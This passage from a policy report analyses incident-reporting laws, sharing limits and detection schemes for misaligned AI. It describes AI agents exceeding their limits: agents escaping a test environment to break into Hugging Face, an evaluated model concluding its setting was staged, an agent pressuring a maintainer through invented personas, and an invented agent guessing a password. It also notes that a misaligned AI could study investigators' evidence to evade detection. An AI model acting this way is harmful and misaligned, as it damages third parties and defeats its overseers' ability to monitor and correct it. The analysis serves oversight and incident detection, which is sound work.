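| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
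| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National regulators | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| NIS2 | National CERT or regulator | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, about a month for a final report |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |

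### Which precursors would trigger a report

This table applies the rules to the nine precursors. It leaves out the separate screening policy for DNA orders.

| Route | Precursor | The three US states | EU AI Act and code | NIS2 and CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-led | Agent acts outside its authorised scope | Only after injury or catastrophic harm, or if it dangerously deceives its developer | After serious harm; the code adds serious breaches | Yes, if the victim is covered and the incident is serious enough |
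| Cyber-led | Unexplained accounts or computing power | No | No | Only if they come from a serious break-in |
| Cyber-led | Theft or copying of model weights | Only after death or injury, or if the model dangerously deceives its developer | Yes under the code | Possibly, if the company is covered |
| Weapons-led | Model gives weapons-relevant help | Only after catastrophic harm | Only after serious harm | No |
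| Weapons-led | Suspicious DNA or RNA order | No | No | No |
| Weapons-led | Intermediary buys for a hidden client | No | No | No |
| Persuasion-led | AI-run accounts shift opinion | No | Only after serious harm or a breach of rights | No |
| Persuasion-led | Private manipulation or recruitment | No specific trigger | Only after serious harm or a breach of rights | No |
| Persuasion-led | Pressure on people in key posts | Only if the model dangerously deceives its developer | Only after serious harm or a breach of rights | No |

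Three invented cases show how the clauses work in practice.

**An agent's break-in.** A customer asks a coding agent to compare water prices. The agent finds a regional water company's login page, guesses a weak password and copies the bills of 40,000 households. The water keeps running and nobody is hurt. The developer's monitoring flags the session the next day.

In California, clause 1 does not apply because the agent took no model weights. The damage is far below the level in clause 2, and clause 3 requires a death or injury. Clause 4 would apply only if the agent had deceived its developer, for example by altering its own logs, and the developer would have to judge whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has no duty to report, and the result is the same in New York and Illinois. In the EU, a developer that has signed the code should probably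 report within five days if it considers the breach serious.

If it were in the EU, the water company would probably have to report the break-in too, under NIS2 and data protection law. It would report a guessed password and an unfamiliar network address, because it has no way of knowing that the intruder was an AI. In the United States, the government could learn of the break-in from the victim, but the only company that knows an AI did it may keep quiet.

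A user tells a model that he is writing a thriller and gets expert-level advice on producing a toxin. A slower classifier flags the conversation two days later, and the developer closes his account. The developer does not know who he is or what he did next.

California's act mentions this kind of help only in its definition of catastrophic risk, and clause 2 still requires the harm to have happened. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The EU's definition also requires a death or another serious harm to have occurred. The developer may call the police, but none of these laws requires it to.

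**A slow campaign of private persuasion.** Suppose the chatbot imagined earlier spends eight months using accurate but one-sided facts to tell users that monitoring AI wastes public money, and some of those users work for regulators.

No clause in the three state laws covers this. The list of catastrophic risks omits persuasion, and clause 4 covers deception of the developer, not of a regulator. An EU lawyer might argue that the campaign breaches the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques, and therefore breaches an obligation that protects fundamental rights. But the ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, which would be hard to show from a series of polite and accurate answers. The developer would also have to decide on which day of the eight months it became aware of an incident.

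### A stress test with ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up their own rules for deciding which incidents deserve attention and tried them on ten cases. They did not test the cases against California's or the EU's law, which they criticise separately. Gomez and Machado (2026) explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that the rules are for deciding when governments need to work together across borders.

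An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the rules' scope, as military uses may be?
3. Does it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
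6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

"Escalate" means that governments should coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is needed.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
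| Chinese state-linked hackers use Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when taken together |
| Influence campaigns by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and hard to reverse |
| Pro-Russian websites plant false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and hard to reverse |
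| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| An agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli military uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI was a way to detect the danger, not its cause |

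The ricin case shows the drawback of asking about causes first. The eighth criterion is meant to catch near misses, but an incident that fails the first criterion is never tested against it. If a chatbot did help the accused, the proof would probably be in a developer's logs, and discarding the case removes one reason to ask for them. Indian police could still investigate.

The alert for the agent appears to concern the matplotlib case, which is the closest of the ten to a misaligned AI pressuring somebody in a key post. The third criterion covers a developer's loss of control, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so it would have been hard to say which developer had lost control.

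Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents are few and that other assessors might judge them differently. Two of the escalations also look less secure than they do in the table. The deepfake and psychological cases reached only level 3 of 5 in any one category of harm, while the rules require level 4. The assessors escalated them because they considered many small harms together, but the severity scale has no method for adding harms across categories.

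### Four reasons that laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns from this work that they think lead to under-detection. They find the first three in existing laws, and the fourth in both those laws and their own rules.

The first problem is requiring a report only once harm is confirmed. A developer may know that somebody has copied its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them, so a law that requires reports only of injuries puts the duty on a company that may not know about them. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report from the first case.

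The statutes largely support this criticism, but the paper misstates California's. It says that stolen weights become reportable after "death, bodily injury, or property damage". Those words come from the act's chapter on whistleblowers, where they help define which employees are protected. The reporting clause omits property damage, so the duty is narrower than the paper claims. The paper is right that clause 4 requires no confirmed harm. It calls this the only such trigger at present, which is true of the two statutes, but the EU code's five-day rule arguably requires no confirmed harm either.

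The second pattern is judging incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate as a moderate harm, so a company that assessed them separately might never reach the reporting threshold. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same cause. The phrase "a single incident" in California's law is an obstacle to doing this, but it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it mainly affects clauses 2 and 4.

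Some thresholds are also too hard to test. An engineer who finds a problem cannot easily tell whether it breaches "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The engineer would need a list of those obligations and a way to recognise a breach of each one in the logs. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion, which are easy to test but very high. Those limits do not govern every report, because under clause 3 a single death caused by loss of control is enough to require one.

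The fourth pattern is treating a lasting condition as an event. OpenAI estimates that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. This has no start date and no single case to report. If the law counted it as an incident, the duty to report would never end; otherwise, nobody would ever have to report it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in the rate instead. The invented persuasion campaign presents the same difficulty, and nobody is measuring its rate.

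### The case for narrow triggers

Legislators had reason to set a high threshold for reporting, because a broader duty might not have become law. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Overload is a serious practical problem. In July 2026 alone, the Loss of Control Observatory found more than two-thirds as many cases as the UK's national cyber team had handled in a year. An agency that had to examine every case of an AI agent ignoring an instruction would have less time for the dangerous ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of reporting in nine US industries, warns that very low thresholds can inundate a system with reports of little use. Companies can be swamped too, since their staff have to check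 alerts from automated monitors to find out whether there is anything to report.

Reporting also costs money. CISA estimated in 2024 that its CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over eleven years. Wei and Heim note that 22 US agencies already have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of which overlap. People may report less if filing is a burden.

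A clear threshold is also harder to dodge. Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited vague rules by denying that defects were related to safety, and in one case later recalled vehicles for the same defect. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion leave less room for such denials than the EU's "serious harm".

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a law that requires reports only of major harm will miss most of the chances to learn. Exemptions can also leave serious incidents unreported. Some US states excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key.

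The overload argument is persuasive against requiring companies to report every odd thing an agent does, but weak against requiring them to report stolen weights, because such thefts should be rare and a company that discovers one will already be investigating. Weapons-relevant answers are a harder case because filters flag many harmless questions from students and novelists, so somebody would have to decide which answers had given real help before sending them to the authorities.

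## Working out how sharing limits delay the joining of evidence

Most of the nine precursors fall below the thresholds at which the law requires a report, so organisations that find evidence of them can choose whether to share it. Limits on sharing sometimes block a transfer outright, but more often they slow it down because staff have to consult a lawyer, remove names or find a recipient who is legally allowed to see the material.

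| Limit | Transfer it mainly affects | Usual effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Message contents to anyone; account records to the government | Blocks, with exceptions | In force |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data to anyone | Slows, sometimes blocks | In force |
| Fear of lawsuits | Cyber evidence between companies, or to the US government | Slows | Legal protection runs until 11 December |
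| Competition law | Plans and capabilities from one developer to another | Slows | No special exemption for AI safety |
| Trade secrets and contracts | Technical details and customer data to outsiders | Slows, sometimes blocks | No general exemption |
| Classification | Intelligence from agencies to companies | Blocks until somebody clears the recipient or declassifies the material | Long-standing |
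| Free-speech concerns | Tips between US agencies and social media platforms | Discourages | A proposed ban on pressuring platforms has stalled |

### What privacy law lets a company pass on

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what US email, messaging and cloud companies may disclose about their customers. Generally, a company that serves the public may not give the contents of customers' messages to anyone else. It may disclose them with the consent of the sender or recipient, to protect its own rights or property, or to a government body if the company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise the government normally needs a warrant or another legal order to get them.

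The Act generally lets a company give account records, such as names and login times, to another company, but not to the government unless there is a legal order or an exception applies. A cloud company with an unexplained account could therefore compare login times with a bank more easily than with the FBI, although its contracts might forbid both.

It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry or store people's messages, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own software. A cautious company would probably treat chatbot conversations as protected until a court decides.

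The GDPR covers almost any information about an identifiable living person, including a login record. A company needs a legal ground to share such data. Protecting a network or reporting a possible crime to the authorities can be one, but the company must weigh its reasons against the person's rights and share no more than necessary. Stricter rules apply to data about health or political opinions, which evidence of private persuasion would often contain. Sending the data to the United States requires further safeguards.

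An AI has no privacy rights under either law, but this helps little early in an investigation, because the account is in somebody's name and the company cannot yet tell whether that person is an ordinary customer, a front or a victim.

### A liability shield with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles for cyber evidence. It lets companies share signs of a cyber threat with one another and with the government despite other laws. It protects them from lawsuits and competition claims for doing so, and exempts what they share from public records requests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies have to remove personal information before sharing.

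That condition protects customers but makes evidence harder to join. If a cloud company deletes the freelancer's name from its warning about his server, a bank that receives the warning cannot look him up.

Congress has let the Act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). It now expires on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but that the Senate has not begun to debate its own version.

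A lapse in CISA 2015 does not forbid sharing, but it creates legal work for companies. During the first lapse, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that companies had lost protection only for new exchanges. Another law firm, DWT, advised companies in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) to review their sharing agreements and look for other legal grounds. A lapse could also affect the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, whose participants may then have to rely on contract terms, as Mondaq notes.

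The practical damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). This would matter here because banks, laboratories and chatbot companies would be new to any arrangement for joining evidence about AI.

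The Act's scope is a more lasting problem. It does not specifically address AI, although Daniel thought a good lawyer could argue that its definitions cover much of what is needed. It was also written for threats to computer systems, so it clearly covers an agent's malicious code but generally not a suspicious DNA order or an attempt to recruit a chatbot user. A company that wants to share evidence from all three routes therefore has the Act's protection for only one of them.

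In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders. The experts blamed much of companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools on uncertainty over liability, according to Bureaucracy Times.

Companies also lost a place to talk with government when the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. CIPAC let US officials and firms in sectors such as energy and banking meet privately, without the open-meeting rules that usually apply to government advisory committees. An auditor should check whether its replacement offers the same confidentiality, and whether it protects members from lawsuits over what they say in meetings.

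### Competitors and their secrets

Competition law matters mostly when one developer wants to share information with another. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates.

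The distinction is easy to apply in ordinary cases. For example, a list of network addresses that an agent used is a technical trace. But the models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI could not have fully explained what that model could do without telling competitors something about its future products.

Officials have been fairly reassuring. The head of the Justice Department's competition division said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and one of his predecessors said that genuine safety work needed no exemption. The department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn. Developers disagree about whether they need an exemption. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could cooperate on safety without it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic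 and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

Private lawsuits are harder to predict. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim from September that four developers coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Although the case is not about exchanging warnings, it may make company lawyers more careful about any meeting between rivals.

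A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the risks for developers that agree to slow down together, and much the same risk arises when they exchange logs. A confidentiality agreement usually solves this, but negotiating one takes much longer during an incident than before it.

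### Secrets that cannot leave the government

Classification mainly stops information from leaving government. An intelligence agency might know that a server belongs to no known person or state, while the company that rents it out does not know this and has no reason to investigate. The agency could brief a cleared employee, but that person might not be allowed to tell the engineers who search the logs.

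Agencies can often declassify the useful part of classified intelligence, such as a network address, without revealing how they got it. GAO reported in 2023 that federal agencies planned to make this easier for threat indicators inside classified systems. The US government also runs a programme that sends such indicators directly to participants' security equipment. Most of them come from government agencies, so the programme can spread a warning quickly once somebody has approved its release. Gekker and colleagues propose sharing classified threat intelligence with AI developers and finding better ways to vet the staff who would receive it.

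### Contact between agencies and platforms

Limits on contact with social media platforms are harder to define because they come partly from caution. The closure of the FBI's task force and similar offices removed many of the people who used to exchange tips. Remaining officials might reasonably wonder whether telling a platform about a suspicious network would look like pressure to remove lawful speech.

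Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the 2015 Act, wants to make such pressure illegal and has refused to support a long-term renewal without an amendment on the subject. The dispute over what the FBI may tell Facebook is therefore also delaying protection for companies that share evidence of break-ins.

A well-written ban could still allow useful tips. An agency could send a platform the network addresses behind a group of accounts and leave the platform to decide what to do. But the law would have to permit this clearly, because an official who was unsure would be safer sending nothing.

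### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
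- threats to models, such as people who try to gain access to them or manipulate them, and the methods they use
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, hacking and acting autonomously

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including profiling attackers, preparing for incidents and improving systems that detect strange behaviour. If one member described how its agent had escaped from a test, another could search its own logs for the same technique.

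According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws by February 2026. They had also used this material to develop guidance on biology and hacking requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. The Forum says this led to real improvements in safety, but it does not say how many warnings members sent or how long they took to arrive, so outsiders cannot judge whether this sharing would work in an emergency.

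The agreement covers some precursors better than others. In it, "threats" means attacks on AI models, so a model that attacks somebody else would have to count as a flaw or a dangerous capability. The published examples do not mention persuasion. Three members, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run large cloud businesses, so members could in principle link a suspicious conversation to a rented server. However, nothing published suggests that the agreement covers cloud customers' records. The developer xAI is not a member, and neither are banks, synthesis companies or governments.

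The Forum argues that early signs and near misses belong in voluntary channels like this one, because companies would share less if sharing a minor oddity could trigger a legal duty to report it. This is a sensible point, though the Forum's members also have an interest in lighter regulation. A private channel doesn't help an official trying to compare evidence from different routes. The Forum says it is exploring how to share information with governments and wants to bring in other leading developers.

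The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted thought better sharing was important but ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness. They may have suspected that building trusted channels takes a lot of work.

### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

The table shows delays in the year's incidents, counted from the day an agent acted, or from the earliest known action if there were several.

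| Incident | Agent acts | Later events | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days |
| | | OpenAI identifies its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
| | | Independent investigators report, 26 August | 46 days |
| Intrusions during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Anthropic discloses them, 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |

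**Hugging Face** noticed the intrusion quickly, largely because of its own AI-based defences. It could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, but not whose agent it was. Its later reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, so the first signs may have appeared slightly before 11 July. Part of the evidence was on public text-sharing and file-sharing sites, which the agent had used to pass itself instructions.

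OpenAI could have made the connection sooner than anyone else, because the agents were its own and the attack was hard to miss for anyone who was looking. Holland & Knight says about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI said on 5 August that its agents had worked together in early May to plan the hack. If that date is right, OpenAI had the earliest evidence about two months before the break-in.

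Legal limits caused little of this delay. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to read its own agents' logs, but its monitoring was not running. Hugging Face could lawfully have sent technical traces to every large developer and asked whether any of their models was missing. It is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so it had no obvious single channel for asking them all. Its public disclosure served as that channel instead, and OpenAI identified its agents four days later.

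The independent report took another 37 days. Investigators need time, and METR described its review as a brief look at specific questions, not a full search for the cause. An analyst trying to join evidence needed the intruder's identity more than the full explanation, and the identity was public by 21 July.

In Anthropic's evaluations, six test runs reached the real systems of three organisations because somebody had left internet access on by mistake. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the evaluations. In one run, the model published a software package that ended up on fifteen computers belonging to people with no connection to the test.

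Anthropic and its partner could have noticed earlier. The model's written reasoning in that run included a passage about how its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, followed by the conclusion that the setting was staged. A simple search for such passages might have found the case within days. The three organisations and the owners of the fifteen computers also had evidence, but could not tell that it came from an AI company's test. Anthropic apparently began its review after the news about Hugging Face, so another company's disclosure may have helped it notice its own problem.

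In the case of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened. That period includes the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell the government, and the dates alone don't show how long each took. Better monitoring would have helped most if the developer didn't notice until September, but if it knew in June, the delay came from reluctance or legal caution. The portal's operator might have found unusual visits in its own records, but it would have had little reason to suspect an AI developer's agent.

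The lapses in the 2015 Act cannot have caused the delay in any of these cases, because the Act was in force from 3 February onwards. Anthropic's delay was clearly due to noticing the problem late, as was much of OpenAI's. Reluctance to disclose is harder to measure, because companies rarely say that they considered staying silent. They do have some reason to hesitate. After the Hugging Face disclosures, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and a House subcommittee asked for a briefing. Both requests were reasonable, but another company's lawyers might conclude from them that disclosure brings trouble.

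The law could probably also delay the joining of evidence for longer than it did in these incidents. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were working on tests, so their logs contained few customer secrets. If an AI worked through an ordinary customer's account, the evidence would be in private messages covered by a confidentiality agreement, and lawyers would have far more to review.

### One maintainer and several partial views

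In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, an agent mixed the cyber and persuasion routes. It targeted the volunteer maintainer of some open-source software, inventing people to press for its malicious code. The institute published its account on 4 August, at most 34 days after the event, and reported no evidence of harm.

The institute could reconstruct the whole attempt because it was running the agent. Had the agent been acting for itself elsewhere, the evidence would probably have been spread out like this:

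| Who | What they would see | What they would probably suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | Several strangers urging him to accept a change | Pushy contributors or a human attacker |
| The website that hosts the code | New accounts that support one another | Spam or one person with several accounts |
| The email provider | A cluster of new addresses | Bulk registration |
| The company running the model | Requests to write code and messages | A customer testing security |
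| A CERT, if somebody reports the code | A malicious file | A criminal or state attack on software |

Each of these explanations is reasonable, so none of them gives an obvious reason to suspect a misaligned AI. The code itself might be the best way to connect the evidence. The maintainer could send the malicious file to a CERT, which could ask developers to search for the same text in their models' output. The 2015 Act would probably protect that exchange, because the file is a sign of a cyber threat. The messages that pressed the maintainer fit the Act less well, and they contain other people's words and names. The evidence of hacking could therefore arrive well before the evidence of persuasion.

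A similar attack, apparently carried out by people rather than AI, shows how long it can take to connect the evidence. In 2022, several accounts sent public emails pressing the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, to accept help from a contributor called "Jia Tan". That contributor gained his trust and later added a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were about half a second slower than usual. The emails had been public for almost two years, but nobody had connected them with an attack because no malicious code had yet turned up. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the accounts.

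Bollinger and colleagues found no single institution that combines network evidence, financial records and the study of how organisations use AI to detect loss of control. The maintainer's case would also require someone to read arguments on software mailing lists.

### Three weak signs and one alarm

An invented example shows how much joining evidence can help and what delay costs. Suppose an analyst is looking at a small online business and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI is running it. Three organisations each hold a sign:

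- A cloud company sees that the business rents more computing power than its sales would explain.
- A chatbot company finds conversations in which one of its models recruited the owner to open accounts.
- A contract laboratory has an order from the business for a client it will not name.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a sign by how many times more often it appears when a misaligned AI is responsible than when one is not. In this example, the ratios are 3 for the cloud company's sign, 4 for the chatbot company's and 5 for the laboratory's. All these numbers are made up, because nobody has enough confirmed cases to measure them.

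The calculation uses odds. A chance of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. If the signs are independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely once the analyst knows whether an AI is responsible, she can multiply the odds by each ratio in turn:

1/999 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 60/999

Odds of 60 to 999 are a probability of 60 in 1,059, or about 5.7 per cent. The same method gives the other results.

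| Signs the analyst has | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| Cloud company | 3 | 0.3% |
| Chatbot company | 4 | 0.4% |
| Laboratory | 5 | 0.5% |
| Cloud and chatbot companies | 12 | 1.2% |
| Cloud company and laboratory | 15 | 1.5% |
| Chatbot company and laboratory | 20 | 2.0% |
| All three | 60 | 5.7% |

Suppose the analyst may open a full investigation once the probability reaches 5 per cent, which requires a combined ratio of about 53. Evidence from only one or two holders would not reach that ratio, so the investigation cannot start until the last sign arrives. The following delays are also invented.

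| Holder | Sign appears | Time to notice | Legal review and transfer | Sign reaches the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Day 0 | 4 days | 10 days | Day 14 |
| Chatbot company | Day 5 | 20 days | 15 days | Day 40 |
| Laboratory | Day 10 | 50 days | 30 days | Day 90 |

The probability reaches 0.3 per cent on day 14 and 1.2 per cent on day 40. The alarm goes off on day 90. It would go off on the same day even if the cloud and chatbot companies shared everything immediately, because the laboratory is the slowest to share.

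A new law that cut every legal review to one day would bring the alarm forward to day 61. Helping the laboratory notice its sign in five days instead of fifty would bring it forward to day 45, without any change to legal reviews. With both changes, the alarm would come on day 26, and the chatbot company would be the slowest holder. An auditor should therefore find out which holder is slowest, and why, before recommending a change to the law.

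The analyst could instead lower the alarm level to 1 per cent and start on day 40. But at a probability of 1.2 per cent, only about one alarm in 84 would be real. At 5.7 per cent, about one in 18 would be, so many innocent businesses would still be investigated.

Removing names also weakens the result. Suppose the laboratory has deleted its customer's details, so there is only an even chance that the order came from this business. If an order from somebody else has no bearing on the analyst's question, its ratio is 1, and the ratio for this sign falls from 5 to 3, the average of 5 and 1. The three signs together then give about 3.5 per cent, which is too low to set off the alarm.

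### When the signs overlap

The calculation also goes wrong if the signs are not independent. An honest owner who automates most of his business might rent a lot of computing power and have long conversations with a chatbot about opening accounts. The automation would then explain both signs, and the analyst would count much of the same evidence twice.

Suppose the chatbot company's sign appears in 40 per cent of AI-run businesses and 10 per cent of others, which gives the ratio of 4. Suppose also that among businesses renting unusual amounts of computing power, the sign appears in 40 per cent of those run by AI and 20 per cent of the others. Once the analyst knows about the computing power, the chatbot sign has a ratio of only 2. The combined ratio falls to 30 and the probability to 2.9 per cent.

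Even a small overlap in the evidence can keep the probability below the level for an investigation. If the figure for those innocent businesses were 12 per cent instead of 10, the final probability would be 4.8 per cent, just below that level. If the chatbot sign added nothing new, the result would be 1.5 per cent, the same as for the cloud company and the laboratory alone.

Sharing can itself create overlap between reports. If an agency warns all three holders about the business, each may look harder and report something slightly odd, so the analyst would receive three reports that partly reflect one tip. She can guard against this by asking each holder what prompted its search and by keeping the original records as well as the conclusions.

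Two signs together are sometimes stronger evidence than their separate ratios suggest. For example, innocent businesses that rent a lot of computing power may almost never order laboratory work for hidden clients. The analyst can learn how rare the combination is only from records of many ordinary businesses, and those records are subject to the same sharing limits as records of suspicious ones.

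## Judging the proposals for closing the gaps

The analyst in that example had the authority to act on evidence that three organisations were willing to send her. Nobody is publicly known to have such a job. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed or started several schemes that could supply parts of it. A scheme is worth having if it turns a "no" in the coverage test into a "yes" for at least one precursor.

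### The US information-sharing centre for AI

Companies in US industries such as banking and water warn one another about threats through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes it as a formal channel for threat intelligence, software flaws and incident reports tied to AI systems.

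The centre does not seem to exist yet. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a "pre-decisional memo" was going round the government and that he knew of no launch date. By late November there was still no public sign of a launch or a budget. An auditor could confuse the government's centre with a separate body in Florida, which has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to the press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025).

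The US centre would mainly improve the fourth answer on the cyber-led route, by giving victims such as Hugging Face the single channel they lacked. But the plan relies heavily on voluntary sharing under the 2015 Act, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out, so members would choose what to show the centre. The government has not made sharing easier, since its replacement for CIPAC omits the old council's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

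IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing ISAC, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary. It says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that its members already exchange warnings about it, and that nothing stops the government from sending them more. This is a good argument about human attackers, but it doesn't cover an AI acting on its own. An existing ISAC could add a category for that, which would probably cost less than a new centre.

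The government may also do part of the job through national standards for developers to report safety incidents, which Trump's AI task force discussed on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If the standards turn out to be binding, they would help more with the fourth question than another voluntary forum would.

### A monitoring body built on public evidence

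Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would continuously watch for AI systems acting outside their authorised limits. It would not regulate companies or respond to emergencies. It would collect users' posts about misbehaving AI, public code, domain and hosting records, and company filings on computer chip purchases. They call the body "federated" because universities, charities, AI safety institutes and individual investigators would all contribute. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses open sources in a similar way to supplement its inspections.

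The paper suggests about $50 million for the first two to three years, roughly an eighth of the proposed cut to CISA's 2027 budget. Most of it would come from philanthropists, with a limit on any one donor's share, and none from AI companies. This would protect the body from influence by the companies it watches, but leave it dependent on donors who may lose interest. One practitioner told Bollinger's team that even the expert groups that detect deepfakes are "hanging on by a thread".

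The proposal would improve the second and third answers, mostly on the cyber-led route, because the body would search for AI suspects from the start. The body does not exist yet, although the Loss of Control Observatory already does one part of its work. The body would have no power to demand records, and the paper acknowledges that the most revealing evidence is private. The paper suggests that AI safety institutes, which have working relationships with developers, could get some of that evidence for the body.

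Success there would make the body a target, like the US clearinghouse for software flaws. A misaligned AI could also study the evidence to learn which of its traces investigators had noticed. Bollinger and colleagues would treat security as a founding requirement and give detailed detection methods only to trusted practitioners. That is sensible but conflicts with their wish for wide participation. The body could start with public posts and domain records, which are less sensitive, and take in private records only after outsiders had tested its security.

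The body would also have to be sceptical of its sources. Some interviewees suspected that dramatic stories of AI "going rogue" serve companies' marketing. On Moltbook, a social network supposedly only for AI agents, people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts.

### An observatory for AI influence

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. It proposes an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would combine limited, privacy-protecting data from platforms with reports from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers. An impartial international team would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish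 verified reports, which national regulators could use as evidence.

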